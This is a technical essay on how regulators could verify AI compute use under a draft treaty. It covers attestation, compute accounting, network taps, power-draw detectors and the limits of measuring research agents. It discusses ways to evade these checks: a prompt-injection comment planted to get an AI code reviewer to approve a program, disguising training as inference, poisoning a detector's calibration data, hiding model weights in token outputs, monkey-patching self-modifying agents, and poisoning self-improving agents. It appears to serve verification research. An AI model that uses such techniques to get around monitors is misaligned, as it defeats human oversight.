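With this method, the operator could prove that it ran one of 52 approved versions of its software without revealing which one. The two sides would still have to decide which versions to approve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that parties who can't judge this themselves may still need outside help.

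*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests a program's actions to protect supercomputers from hijacked AI agents. A profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that an agent may use. Software on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and signs the record every second, and a central verifier compares the record with the profile. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack, usually within about half a second, and raised no alarms over 42 harmless actions.

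Li and colleagues say the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, so an action that the profile should forbid but doesn't will pass. AEGIS also assumes that the defender controls the cluster, whereas in a workload declaration the prover does. AEGIS could detect a serving program writing a large new file, but not the GPU calculations that produced the file's contents.

All of these schemes still require someone to decide what counts as acceptable and to recognize it, as do the PAL\*M certificates of Chantasantitam and colleagues.

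### Checking secret code

The operator may refuse to let anyone read its serving software. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) shows how to check a program inside a TEE while keeping its code secret. The developer's compiler inserts guards before sensitive operations such as writing to memory. A small public program inside the TEE then reads the compiled code and refuses to run it if any guard is missing. Outsiders attest this public checker without seeing the code it checks.

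The checker has about 2,000 lines of source code, few enough for both sides to read. The guards slowed programs by 20% on average, or about 10% without protection against side channels, which leak information through things like timing. The checker's policies only prevent a program from leaking data or modifying its own code, so a training program could satisfy them all.

A regulator could use the same arrangement with a more capable reviewer, either a checking program or an AI model. The operator first attests the TEE to confirm that it contains the agreed reviewer, then uploads its encrypted source code. The reviewer examines the source, and the TEE itself compiles it so that the operator can't show one program and run another. The TEE releases a signed statement with the hash of the compiled program, the hash of the reviewer and a verdict of "approved" or "rejected". If the program is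 approved, the regulator adds its hash to the reference values.

If the operator can see how the reviewer works, it may privately test thousands of disguised programs until one passes. Baker and colleagues note that confidential computing could hide even the weights of an AI model that does the inspecting. The operator may then worry that the hidden reviewer is spying on it. But if the TEE releases only the hashes and one pass-or-fail verdict a week, the verdicts could carry at most 52 bits a year, fewer than seven letters of text. The TEE should be in a machine that neither side can open alone, since physical attacks could expose both sides' secrets.

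### How far to trust the reviewer

The verdict is only as reliable as the reviewer, because a TEE can prove that a particular reviewer approved a program but not that the reviewer understood it.

AI makes careful review much less work. An auditor who must approve 52 versions a year may skim most of them, but a model can read every line of every version. AI has also made formal verification easier. In 2020, Liu and colleagues avoided formal proofs because a proof could be 1,000 times as long as the program, and the methods of the time couldn't handle large blocks of code, such as those over 10,000 instructions. AI models have since become far better at reading code and writing proofs, so those limits are a poor guide to what a regulator could do in 2026.

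It is harder to say how well AI finds deliberately disguised code. Baker and colleagues list inspection by a trained model as an option but give no figures for its accuracy. Success at finding accidental bugs is weak evidence, because the operator can use an equally good model to write the disguise. If the reviewer misses 1% of disguised training routines, an operator who can test disguises against it beforehand will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that passes, while an operator who gets only one real attempt, with a penalty for failure, has a 99% chance of being caught. Keeping the reviewer secret may therefore matter as much as making it more accurate.

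The operator could also attack an AI reviewer directly, for example by putting a comment in the source code that tells the reviewer to approve the program. Li and colleagues explain that language models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from text in the data they read. Removing comments and renaming variables before the review would stop the crudest attempts.

The best reviewer might also come from the company under inspection or from a rival country. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that an AI system both sides trusted would be very useful for checking complex properties, but that such a system depended on the technology developing favorably. Each side could instead bring its own reviewer, with approval required from both.

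But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, which is difficult to write even for a serving program. The regulator might ask for proof that nothing changes the weights after the program loads them. A program could meet this requirement and still train the model by updating adapter layers, which are small additions that leave the original weights unchanged. A ban on storing anything between requests would prevent this, but it would also prevent the program from saving the earlier part of a conversation to avoid processing it again. The specification would have to define exactly which data the program may keep and how it may use them.

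Confirming that the measured code does what the declaration says seems achievable for a serving program that the operator has kept simple, especially if a secret AI reviewer also looks for anything the specification missed. A program that runs code written by the model is harder to approve because that code does not exist during the review.

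## Whether anything was left undeclared

The certificate for the March fine-tuning run accounts for about three and a half of the 7.2 million GPU-hours that the operator's 10,000 GPUs provide in 30 days. The regulator learns nothing about the rest from it. Condition D, completeness, requires the declarations to cover all relevant use of the chips.

An operator could leave work undeclared in two ways. It could run a forbidden job in confidential mode and delete the certificate, or it could restart some GPUs with confidential mode off, so that no certificate was created. NVIDIA's GPUs still work with the mode off, and run slightly faster. If the operator switched the mode back on before the regulator's next challenge, the new report would match the previous one.

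*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules on AI computing in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. All three relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

### Having the chips keep count

Baker and colleagues outline on-chip remedies that build on their labeling protocol, in which approved system software on every chip observes each job. That software could also record how many certificates the chip had issued or was still preparing, using storage that can only count upward, such as a row of fuses that the chip burns one at a time. The regulator would request the count, signed together with a fresh random number. If a chip's count was 410 on March 1 and 431 on March 31, the operator would have to give the regulator 21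 certificates from that chip.

A chip without such storage could keep its certificates in ordinary memory, as long as it never lost power. To check that it hadn't, the regulator could give the chip an encrypted password at startup and ask for it back at the end of the month. This seems impractical for a large cluster. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues cite. At that rate, the operator's cluster would have about 144 interruptions a month, and each could erase some certificates.

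A count is complete only if the software that keeps it is always running, so the regulator also needs proof that nobody replaced the firmware between two reports. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to get it:

- A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off. Hardware companies have tried this before, but their versions had exploitable flaws.
- A hardware counter could go up with every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware. At 1.4 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero every three seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last over 400 years.
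- The regulator could send attestation requests at random times and demand an answer before the operator has time to restore the approved firmware. If each GPU received one request a day on average, a GPU that ran other firmware for three days would have about a 5% chance of escaping notice. This requires a live connection, which may be impossible if the cluster is cut off from outside networks for security.
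- Electricity meters could show that the chip ran without interruption.

The cluster could also contain chips that never run the approved software. A rogue GPU could do part of a training run without logging anything, or a rogue CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU. To prevent this, compliant chips could check that every other chip in the cluster has a certificate signed by the regulator. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip's identity in the job's certificate, which would reveal any extra or missing chips. Encryption or repeated challenges would then stop the operator from swapping a chip after the check.

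The NVIDIA report described earlier contains no count of certificates or of unapproved clock cycles. The H100 does have counters for arithmetic operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them weak against a dishonest operator because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that proper on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues also mention licenses that an operator must keep renewing to use its chips at full capability, which would give the operator a reason to hand over certificates on time.

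### Accounting for 7.2 million GPU-hours

The regulator could instead start from the total and ask the operator to explain every GPU-hour, an approach called *compute accounting*. If the regulator knows how many GPUs the operator has, and each certificate records the GPU-hours behind it, a missing certificate leaves a hole in the total. The accounts for one month might look like this:

| Entry | GPU-hours | Evidence |
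|---|---|---|
| Serving model B | 6,480,000 | Certificates |
| Fine-tuning | 36,000 | Certificates |
| Idle time, repairs and restarts | 640,000 | The operator's logs |
| Unexplained | 44,000 | None |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** | 10,000 GPUs × 720 hours |

The regulator has to tolerate some discrepancy, because machines crash mid-job and records are never perfect. Even a 1% tolerance would let 72,000 GPU-hours go undeclared. One eight-GPU server running all month uses 5,760, so the operator could leave 12 servers undeclared and still pass.

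At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 72,000 GPU-hours come to about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the draft treaty's limit for a training run. But the treaty also has a limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). One month's tolerance would be enough to reach that limit.

It would help to keep a separate account for each GPU and carry unexplained hours over from month to month. Gaps in an honest operator's records should be short and scattered, so 12 servers with no records for a whole month would stand out even if the total unexplained time was within tolerance. The operator could respond by diverting every GPU for about 14 minutes a day. But a training run would need many GPUs at the same time, so the regulator could look for gaps that coincide.

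Idle time is harder to check because an idle GPU has no job to certify. The 640,000 idle hours in the table are almost nine times the tolerance, and a GPU that the operator lists as idle could be training with confidential mode off. The regulator would need a power meter or other outside evidence to detect this.

The operator could also overstate how long its declared jobs took. Baker and colleagues propose to calculate the time a job should have needed:

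GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed here are about 40% of an H100's peak. If the regulator accepts 40% and the operator secretly achieves 44%, every job finishes in 91% of the declared time. This frees about 590,000 of the 6.5 million GPU-hours listed in the table for declared jobs.

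Utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The regulator could assume the best rate anyone is likely to achieve, but then an honest operator with slower software could not account for all its GPU time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help. They also suggest monitoring each job's power pattern, which might change if the operator found a faster method.

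### Evidence from outside the chip

If the chips sign the records, an operator that can forge reports can also forge the accounts. Three other kinds of evidence do not depend on the chip's own report, though each has blind spots that a genuine report would cover:

| Method | What it can reveal that attestation misses | What attestation can show that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping network traffic | Data that belong to no declared job, even from GPUs with confidential mode off | Which program ran on each GPU, including for jobs that send nothing past the tap |
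| Re-running declared work | A declared result that the declared program could not have produced, even if the signature is valid | Which chips did the work, and with what firmware and settings |
| Measuring power or current | A GPU that trains while its records show inference or idle time | Which program and model ran |

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every link between a data center and the outside world. Traffic leaving the data center goes through four steps:

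1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding. Some fields have to be random. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send a message through their timing.
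3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the prover a copy of that signal, so the prover can confirm that nothing else gets out.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the data behind them to a secure facility. The facility can rerun the declared model on a customer's prompt, for example, and compare the answers.

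If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out, not to detect the run directly. In an earlier example, the operator hid one bit of a secret 8-billion-parameter model in every token of customer text and copied the whole model out in under two hours. Rerunning a sample of answers would expose that, but GPUs can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the regulator has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can still hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, copying out the same model would take about 18 hours, and copying out the 397 GB of Qwen 3.5 would take about 37 days. Software that gives exactly the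 same result every time could reduce the leak much further, and DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

Some research results fit in a few bits, and Cankaya and colleagues concede that blocking every bit is probably futile. Their design also assumes that the operator has no other way to get data out, such as a hidden radio. They have not yet built the hardware, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

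Taps inside the cluster could observe the work itself. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers, where links carry on the order of 100 GB per second. Each tap would fill a 1 TB drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Tapping the links between individual GPUs is much harder because those links are faster and often proprietary. A tap outside an eight-GPU server would miss everything those GPUs exchange with one another, and a tap outside a Vera Rubin rack would miss the exchanges among its 72 GPUs.

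The regulator would also have to work out from the samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They suggest a simpler check that might limit what a cluster can hide. The regulator would fill most of the cluster's memory with random data and ask for the data back. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, which a 100 GB-per-second link could fill in under seven seconds. If the server returned all the data, it would have had little room for a secret model at that moment.

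### When the tap records only encrypted data

Confidential mode undermines the taps inside the cluster. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU and, on Blackwell and Rubin, between GPUs. If the CVMs also encrypt what they send to other servers, a tap between servers would record only ciphertext. A regulator that requires confidential mode for its certificates may therefore lose its best independent check on those certificates.

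One solution is to put the tap where the data are unencrypted, and Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway just behind the point where the data center removes internet encryption. Where the internal traffic is also encrypted, they would hash the ciphertext and have the operator save the keys. The secure facility could then decrypt the data after a challenge, once the keys were no longer in use. An operator choosing its own keys might hide messages in them, so the two sides may have to generate the keys jointly, as they do with the random packet fields.

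Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys with analysis chips that the operator supervises, if the hardware allows it. They also suggest using confidential mode only for occasional tests on a small part of the cluster. A third possibility is to have the taps themselves encrypt traffic between servers.

Saving the keys looks like the best option because it preserves both the certificates and the taps. It should be feasible for traffic between CPU and GPU, since the driver in the CVM has a copy of those keys and an approved version of the driver could store them. For traffic between GPUs, NVIDIA might have to change its firmware. Turning confidential mode off would be easier, but most of the cluster would then produce no certificates and the operator's weights would lose their protection.

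### Re-running a sample of the work

To check a declared training run, the regulator can repeat parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The regulator picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, loads the first on a trusted cluster, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks that the result is close to the second. For inference, the regulator reruns a random sample of prompts. The regulator supplies and guards the cluster's chips, and the operator controls what information leaves the cluster. Repeating 1% of the month's work would take up to 72,000 GPU-hours, or 100 GPUs running full-time for the month.

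A successful rerun shows that the declared program leads from one checkpoint to the next. The regulator also has to rule out that the operator made up the record without doing the declared run, such as by joining the first half of one run to the second half of another. If the record has 1,000 segments and only the one at the join is false, rerunning 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights.

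They also want the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which would defeat any forgery that depends on carefully ordered data. Another test checks whether the model remembers the data it saw most recently, as a model in training normally does. But random ordering doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments.

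An undeclared job has no record to rerun, so rerunning helps check completeness only by confirming the amount of computing that the accounts list for declared jobs. The operator can try to inflate that figure in three ways. It can declare the same job twice, which the regulator can catch by searching for duplicates. It can choose prompts whose answers are easy to predict without running the model, so the regulator should also ask for the model's intermediate calculations. Or it can submit code containing calculations whose results the program never uses, and skip them in the real run. Baker and colleagues consider this last trick the hardest to counter.

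### Measuring power and current

Training has a recognizable effect on the current a GPU draws, which dips briefly at the end of each training step because the chip is mostly waiting for memory while the program updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

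They then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught only 48–88% of samples of the fourth, which mixed short updates of a small adapter into ordinary inference. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% compared with ordinary training of the full model.

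Kimpson ran the detector described earlier, which learns only from declared work, continuously for a day. He hid 188 episodes of training, each between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 10,000 detectors would raise about 800,000 false alarms a month. A regulator would need a stricter rule or a second test before sending inspectors.

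The operator could also corrupt the recordings that the detector learns from. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the detector miss training that ran alongside inference. It still recognized ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the regulator supervise the recordings and test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work. Attestation could help by showing which program ran during the recordings. All these results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguises to the detector.

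Power data are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and assumed an operator who does everything possible to save energy for secret work. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying ordinary numbers, for example, so the operator can run the declared job on cheap data and use the difference. The hidden work, as a share of the GPU's full capacity, is at most

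*β* = min[ *h*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*r*₃ + *b*, *γ*(1 − *h*) ].

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work needs. Each declared operation uses between *r*₂ and *r*₁ of energy, and each hidden operation uses at least *r*₃. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the power the GPU uses apart from computing, and *γ* is how much faster the hidden type of arithmetic runs. The first expression limits the hidden work by energy, and the second limits it by the time left on the chip.

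For declared 16-bit arithmetic and hidden 8-bit arithmetic, the energy values were *r*₁ = 2.19, *r*₂ = 1.10 and *r*₃ = 0.51 picojoules, with *b* ≈ 0.26 and *γ* = 2. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both expressions give about 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out a hidden workload with more operations than the GPU could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. A real operator may not reach this upper bound, but the researchers built a schedule that hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

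The bound falls to 0.34 if the regulator re-runs the declared work and knows what clock speed the operator used. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to measure that speed. The bound falls to 0.059 if the regulator also assumes that the GPU was never cold and that the hidden work resembles the two language-model workloads the researchers measured. Even if that figure applied to a whole cluster, which they do not claim, the operator could still hide the equivalent of about 425,000 GPU-hours at full speed. A power meter is thus better suited to checking what kind of work a GPU does, or whether it is really idle, than to accounting for all of its work to within 1%.

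A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than 10,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, simulates a data center with one dominant workload and a background of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. Training repeats the same steps, and the detector follows the resulting rhythm in the power draw as its frequency drifts. According to Kimpson, the detector can find training hidden in declared inference. All the power data was simulated, so the method still needs a test on a real data center.

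### Chips that nobody has declared

A meter or a tap is useful only in a building that the regulator knows about, and attestation cannot reveal a chip that never sends a report. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the other 4.5 million are traceable too, but that about a million, enough for 100 clusters like the operator's, may remain unaccounted for.

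A second cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 GPUs looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 GPUs fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner actively concealed it.

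At the rate assumed throughout, even the hundred H100s in that container would reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in less than ten months. Tracking new chips from the factory is feasible because very few companies can make them. For chips already sold, a regulator has to rely on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

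## Why identifying a research agent's code does not identify its research

Even if the regulator has genuine reports, has reviewed the code behind every hash and can account for all 7.2 million GPU-hours, it still depends on condition E, which is that knowing the code tells it what the operator used the chips for.

A Python interpreter, the program that runs scripts written in Python, shows how this condition can fail. Much AI software runs on one, and its hash is the same whether the script calculates a payroll or trains a model on nerve-agent recipes. Reviewing the interpreter's source code doesn't reveal which script it is running. Even a formal proof that the interpreter has no bugs would establish only that it executes scripts as written.

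For ordinary software, the regulator can require a measurement of the script as well. The script exists before the run, so an auditor can read it and add its hash to the reference values. A research agent writes most of its scripts during the run, so an auditor can't read them beforehand.

### Four programs, from fixed to open-ended

Programs differ in how much of their behavior is fixed when they start. For the March fine-tuning run, the code and data named in the certificate determine the result, apart from small rounding differences. A regulator whose auditor has read both therefore knows what the chips did.

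A hyperparameter search is a little less predictable. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how far each step moves the weights. A search over five step sizes, four batch sizes and three numbers of passes through the data has 60 combinations. The regulator can't know in advance which will work best, but every combination runs the same training program on the same data. If each took as much computing as the March run, the search would need about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The measured code therefore identifies the kind of activity and limits its size.

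An automated search over program variants changes the code itself. For example, it might look for a better update rule, the formula that turns gradients into changes in the weights. If a rule has ten lines and each line is one of 30 allowed operations, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible rules, too many for anyone to review. But the measured program contains the list of allowed operations and the function that scores each rule. An auditor who reads the scoring function can see that the search rewards faster training, so the regulator knows the purpose of the search but not which rule it will find.

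The measured code of an open-ended research agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the ordinary software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and stores its results. The code may contain no list of allowed operations and no scoring function, and the goal may be one sentence of English. The agent decides which experiments would serve the goal and what counts as success, and it can revise these decisions after each result. A regulator can learn from the code which tools the agent has and perhaps how many chips it can use, but very little about the research.

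### How much research agents already do

At the leading labs, agents already do much of the work, though mostly on tasks that people give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

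OpenAI published newer figures in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes alongside a measurement by Anthropic:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
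| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |

"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Both companies' trends need some caution, because OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated and Anthropic relied partly on Claude to rate its own contribution.

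An outside assessment points the same way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance.

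OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write. This could be changing. The company's researchers sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents are no easier to verify when humans are involved. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September analysis involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention gave the agent new input after it started, so a measurement taken at launch could not have covered it.

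### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on a research agent's measured code can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attestation can fix the agent's harness, weights and starting instructions.
2. What the agent does also depends on later inputs, the results of its tools and chance.
3. The declaration is about a kind of activity, such as "research on faster inference".
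4. The same measured agent can carry out both permitted and forbidden kinds of activity.
5. Therefore, the measurement cannot settle which kind the agent carried out.

In symbols, let *M* be everything that the report measures, *x* everything the agent receives afterwards, and *r* its random choices. The full course of the run is then

*T* = *F*(*M*, *x*, *r*),

and the kind of activity, *k*(*T*), depends on that course. If one pair (*x*, *r*) leads to permitted research and another leads to forbidden research, *M* does not determine *k*. An honest operator and a dishonest one who run this agent will send the regulator the same report, so the report can't help the regulator tell them apart.

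The first premise assumes a lot about attestation, since nobody has yet produced such a certificate for a large cluster. The second describes how these systems normally work. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can soon diverge. Each new experimental result also affects what the agent tries next.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the rule. If an operator declared only that its agent would use no more than eight GPUs, or no more than 10¹⁹ operations, an approved harness could enforce the limit and the report would be good evidence of compliance. But some proposed rules concern the subject of the research. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the draft treaty would restrict both large training runs and research likely to advance frontier AI, because better algorithms and data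 could otherwise make up for the limits on chips. Scher leaves open exactly which research a treaty should prohibit.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the model. A small model that can only rearrange GPU instructions might be incapable of research on training. The general coding agents that labs use today do not have this limit. OpenAI found its agents doing more work in every phase of research between January and August, from design and coding to running experiments and analyzing the results.

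Attestation still has some use for agents, because it lets the regulator rule out anything that the approved harness makes impossible. But a harness that allows an agent to do useful AI research usually leaves a lot possible.

### An agent that was supposed to speed up inference

In May, the operator declares that a research agent will use one server with eight H100s for 30 days. The regulator permits research on cheaper inference and prohibits research on better training methods. The agent's starting instruction is to reduce the cost of serving model B without making its answers worse. A plausible month might go as follows:

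1. The agent finds that the server spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so it stores them with fewer bits.
2. Model B's answers get worse. The agent fine-tunes the smaller model briefly to repair the damage, which is a common remedy.
3. The fine-tuning is slow, so the agent tries several update rules. One reaches the same quality in 60% of the steps.
4. To find out whether this was a quirk of model B, the agent trains a few small models from scratch with the old rule and the new one. The new rule wins again.
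5. In its final report, the agent describes a cheaper way to serve model B and, near the end, the new update rule.

The first two steps are permitted, the third is arguable, and the fourth is forbidden. If the agent had stopped after the second step, the measurements of its harness, weights and starting instructions would have been identical. A current probe on the GPUs wouldn't settle whether the agent had gone further either, because the permitted work already included training.

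Nobody in this case intended to break the rules. An operator who wanted to break them could do so by sending the agent a message on May 10 asking why the fine-tuning takes so long. If a program is written to mislead, its hidden routine is at least in the code the auditor reads. Here the auditor could read every line of the harness and find nothing wrong, because the forbidden experiments did not exist yet.

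Agents are still uneven at this kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. For now, an agent with this assignment would probably need frequent help from engineers, and the starting measurement would also miss their messages.

The two kinds of research also overlap. FlashAttention, a 2022 method, computes the same result as the standard attention calculation in a language model but needs less time and memory, in both inference and training. An agent that discovered something similar in May could truthfully report it as faster inference, and the operator could still use it in its next training run.

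### Code, ideas and changes to the agent itself

A run can escape its starting measurements in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The first is code that the agent writes while it runs. The harness can hash each script before running it and add the hash to a run-time register, so the operator can't later deny that the script ran. But the hash won't match any reference value. If 100 agents each wrote 50 scripts a day, the regulator would receive 150,000 unfamiliar hashes a month, compared with one a week for the operator's serving software. The regulator could have AI review the scripts, but it would then be relying on that review, rather than the hashes, to identify the research.

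Results can also leave the data center as text or ideas. The Chinchilla scaling rule, one of the most valuable discoveries about language models, is often summarized as training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. An engineer could read a rule like that in an agent's report, remember it and apply it in another data center. If the agent had instead produced new weights, the regulator could at least look for their hash in later certificates.

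An agent may not even need to run experiments on the declared chips. Scher points out that models can think through research ideas and write the code for experiments using inference alone. The operator's cluster might therefore only serve model B, as declared, while the requests come from a research project elsewhere. This is a serious gap in inference-only verification, because proving that no training took place does not rule out research.

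The third way is for the agent to change its own harness or weights. Several research groups have built coding agents that change their own harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that runs on a fixed model and edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, lets it write a modified version of itself and tests the result on coding tasks. The agent cannot change the outer process that manages the archive. A regulator could therefore measure the model and this outer process once, but every new version of the agent has different code.

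Newer systems vary the method. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts before deciding what to change, whereas earlier systems typically learned from one agent's attempt at one task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. The survey also describes Gödel Agent, which uses "monkey patching" to replace parts of its own code in memory while it is running. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash would still match the reference value after the agent had changed.

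*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows how much later inputs can matter. The researchers altered the practice tasks that three self-modifying coding agents used to evaluate and improve themselves. Two of the agents needed no other substantive modification, but for the third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers first had to change one of its internal prompts. The attack did not always work. When it did, later versions wrote insecure code even on ordinary tasks, and the change often persisted after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A regulator who had measured the first two agents' original code and weights would have had no warning of how later versions would behave.

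Self-modification also occurs outside academic prototypes. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes much of its own later versions, which people then review.

A regulator could require a new measurement whenever the harness changes. This would catch monkey patching only if something outside the agent's reach monitored its memory, as EVOLVE does for small programs on a CPU. Requiring new measurements would also bring back the problem of unfamiliar hashes. Changes to the weights are easier to follow, because linked certificates can trace them. The regulator would then know that the model had changed, but not how the agent's research would change as a result. An agent can also save notes for later sessions, which may redirect its work without altering the harness or the weights.

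### Could the regulator measure every input?

The most direct reply to the argument is to expand *M* to include everything. The harness could record every message, tool result and random choice, then bind a hash of the record into the certificate. PAL\*M already does something like this for chat sessions. If the software is deterministic, the regulator could also replay part of the run to confirm that the record is accurate.

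This removes the gap in the second premise, because fixing *M*, *x* and *r* fixes the course of the run. But the regulator can't compare the hash of the record with a reference value, because nobody knew beforehand what the record would contain. Someone has to read it and decide whether the May project crossed the line at step 3 or step 4. A hundred GPUs running agents at 1,000 tokens per second each would produce about 260 billion tokens a month, so an AI system would have to do nearly all the reading.

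Attestation would still be useful because it could show that the record is authentic, but whoever read the record would have to judge the research.

### Could it test the agent beforehand?

Testers could also evaluate the agent before it is approved. They could give it 1,000 research assignments on making inference cheaper and count how often it strays into research on training. The approved hash would then identify an agent with a known tendency to stay within the rules.

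A perfect test score does not rule out violations. If the agent never goes off topic in 1,000 independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 0.3% of similar assignments. An operator who ran 10,000 assignments could still have up to about 30 violations each month if it ran that many monthly. More importantly, the estimate applies only to assignments like those in the test, and the operator chooses the real assignments. An agent that stays on topic when left alone may behave differently when an engineer steers it toward training methods.

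It would be better to show that the agent is incapable of forbidden research. Scher discusses removing the relevant skills from a model, training it to refuse, or testing that it can't do the work, and finds that all three have trouble withstanding determined attempts to get around them. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. Scher therefore favors a list of approved models over a list of prohibited ones. This seems sensible for models clearly too weak to help with AI research. It would not suit an operator using a strong research agent on a permitted topic, because permitted and forbidden research require many of the same skills.

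### Could it take away the dangerous tools?

Narrowing the agent's tools is more promising. Suppose the agent can use the chips only by submitting a GPU program to the harness, which checks that the program produces the same outputs as the existing one and returns only the running time. The agent could still speed up model B's serving, but it couldn't have carried out steps 2 to 4 of the May project.

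This works because it turns the open-ended agent back into a search over program variants, with a scoring function that is part of the measured code. The regulator gives up some of the agent's usefulness for a clearer account of what the agent is doing, which may be a good trade for many engineering jobs.

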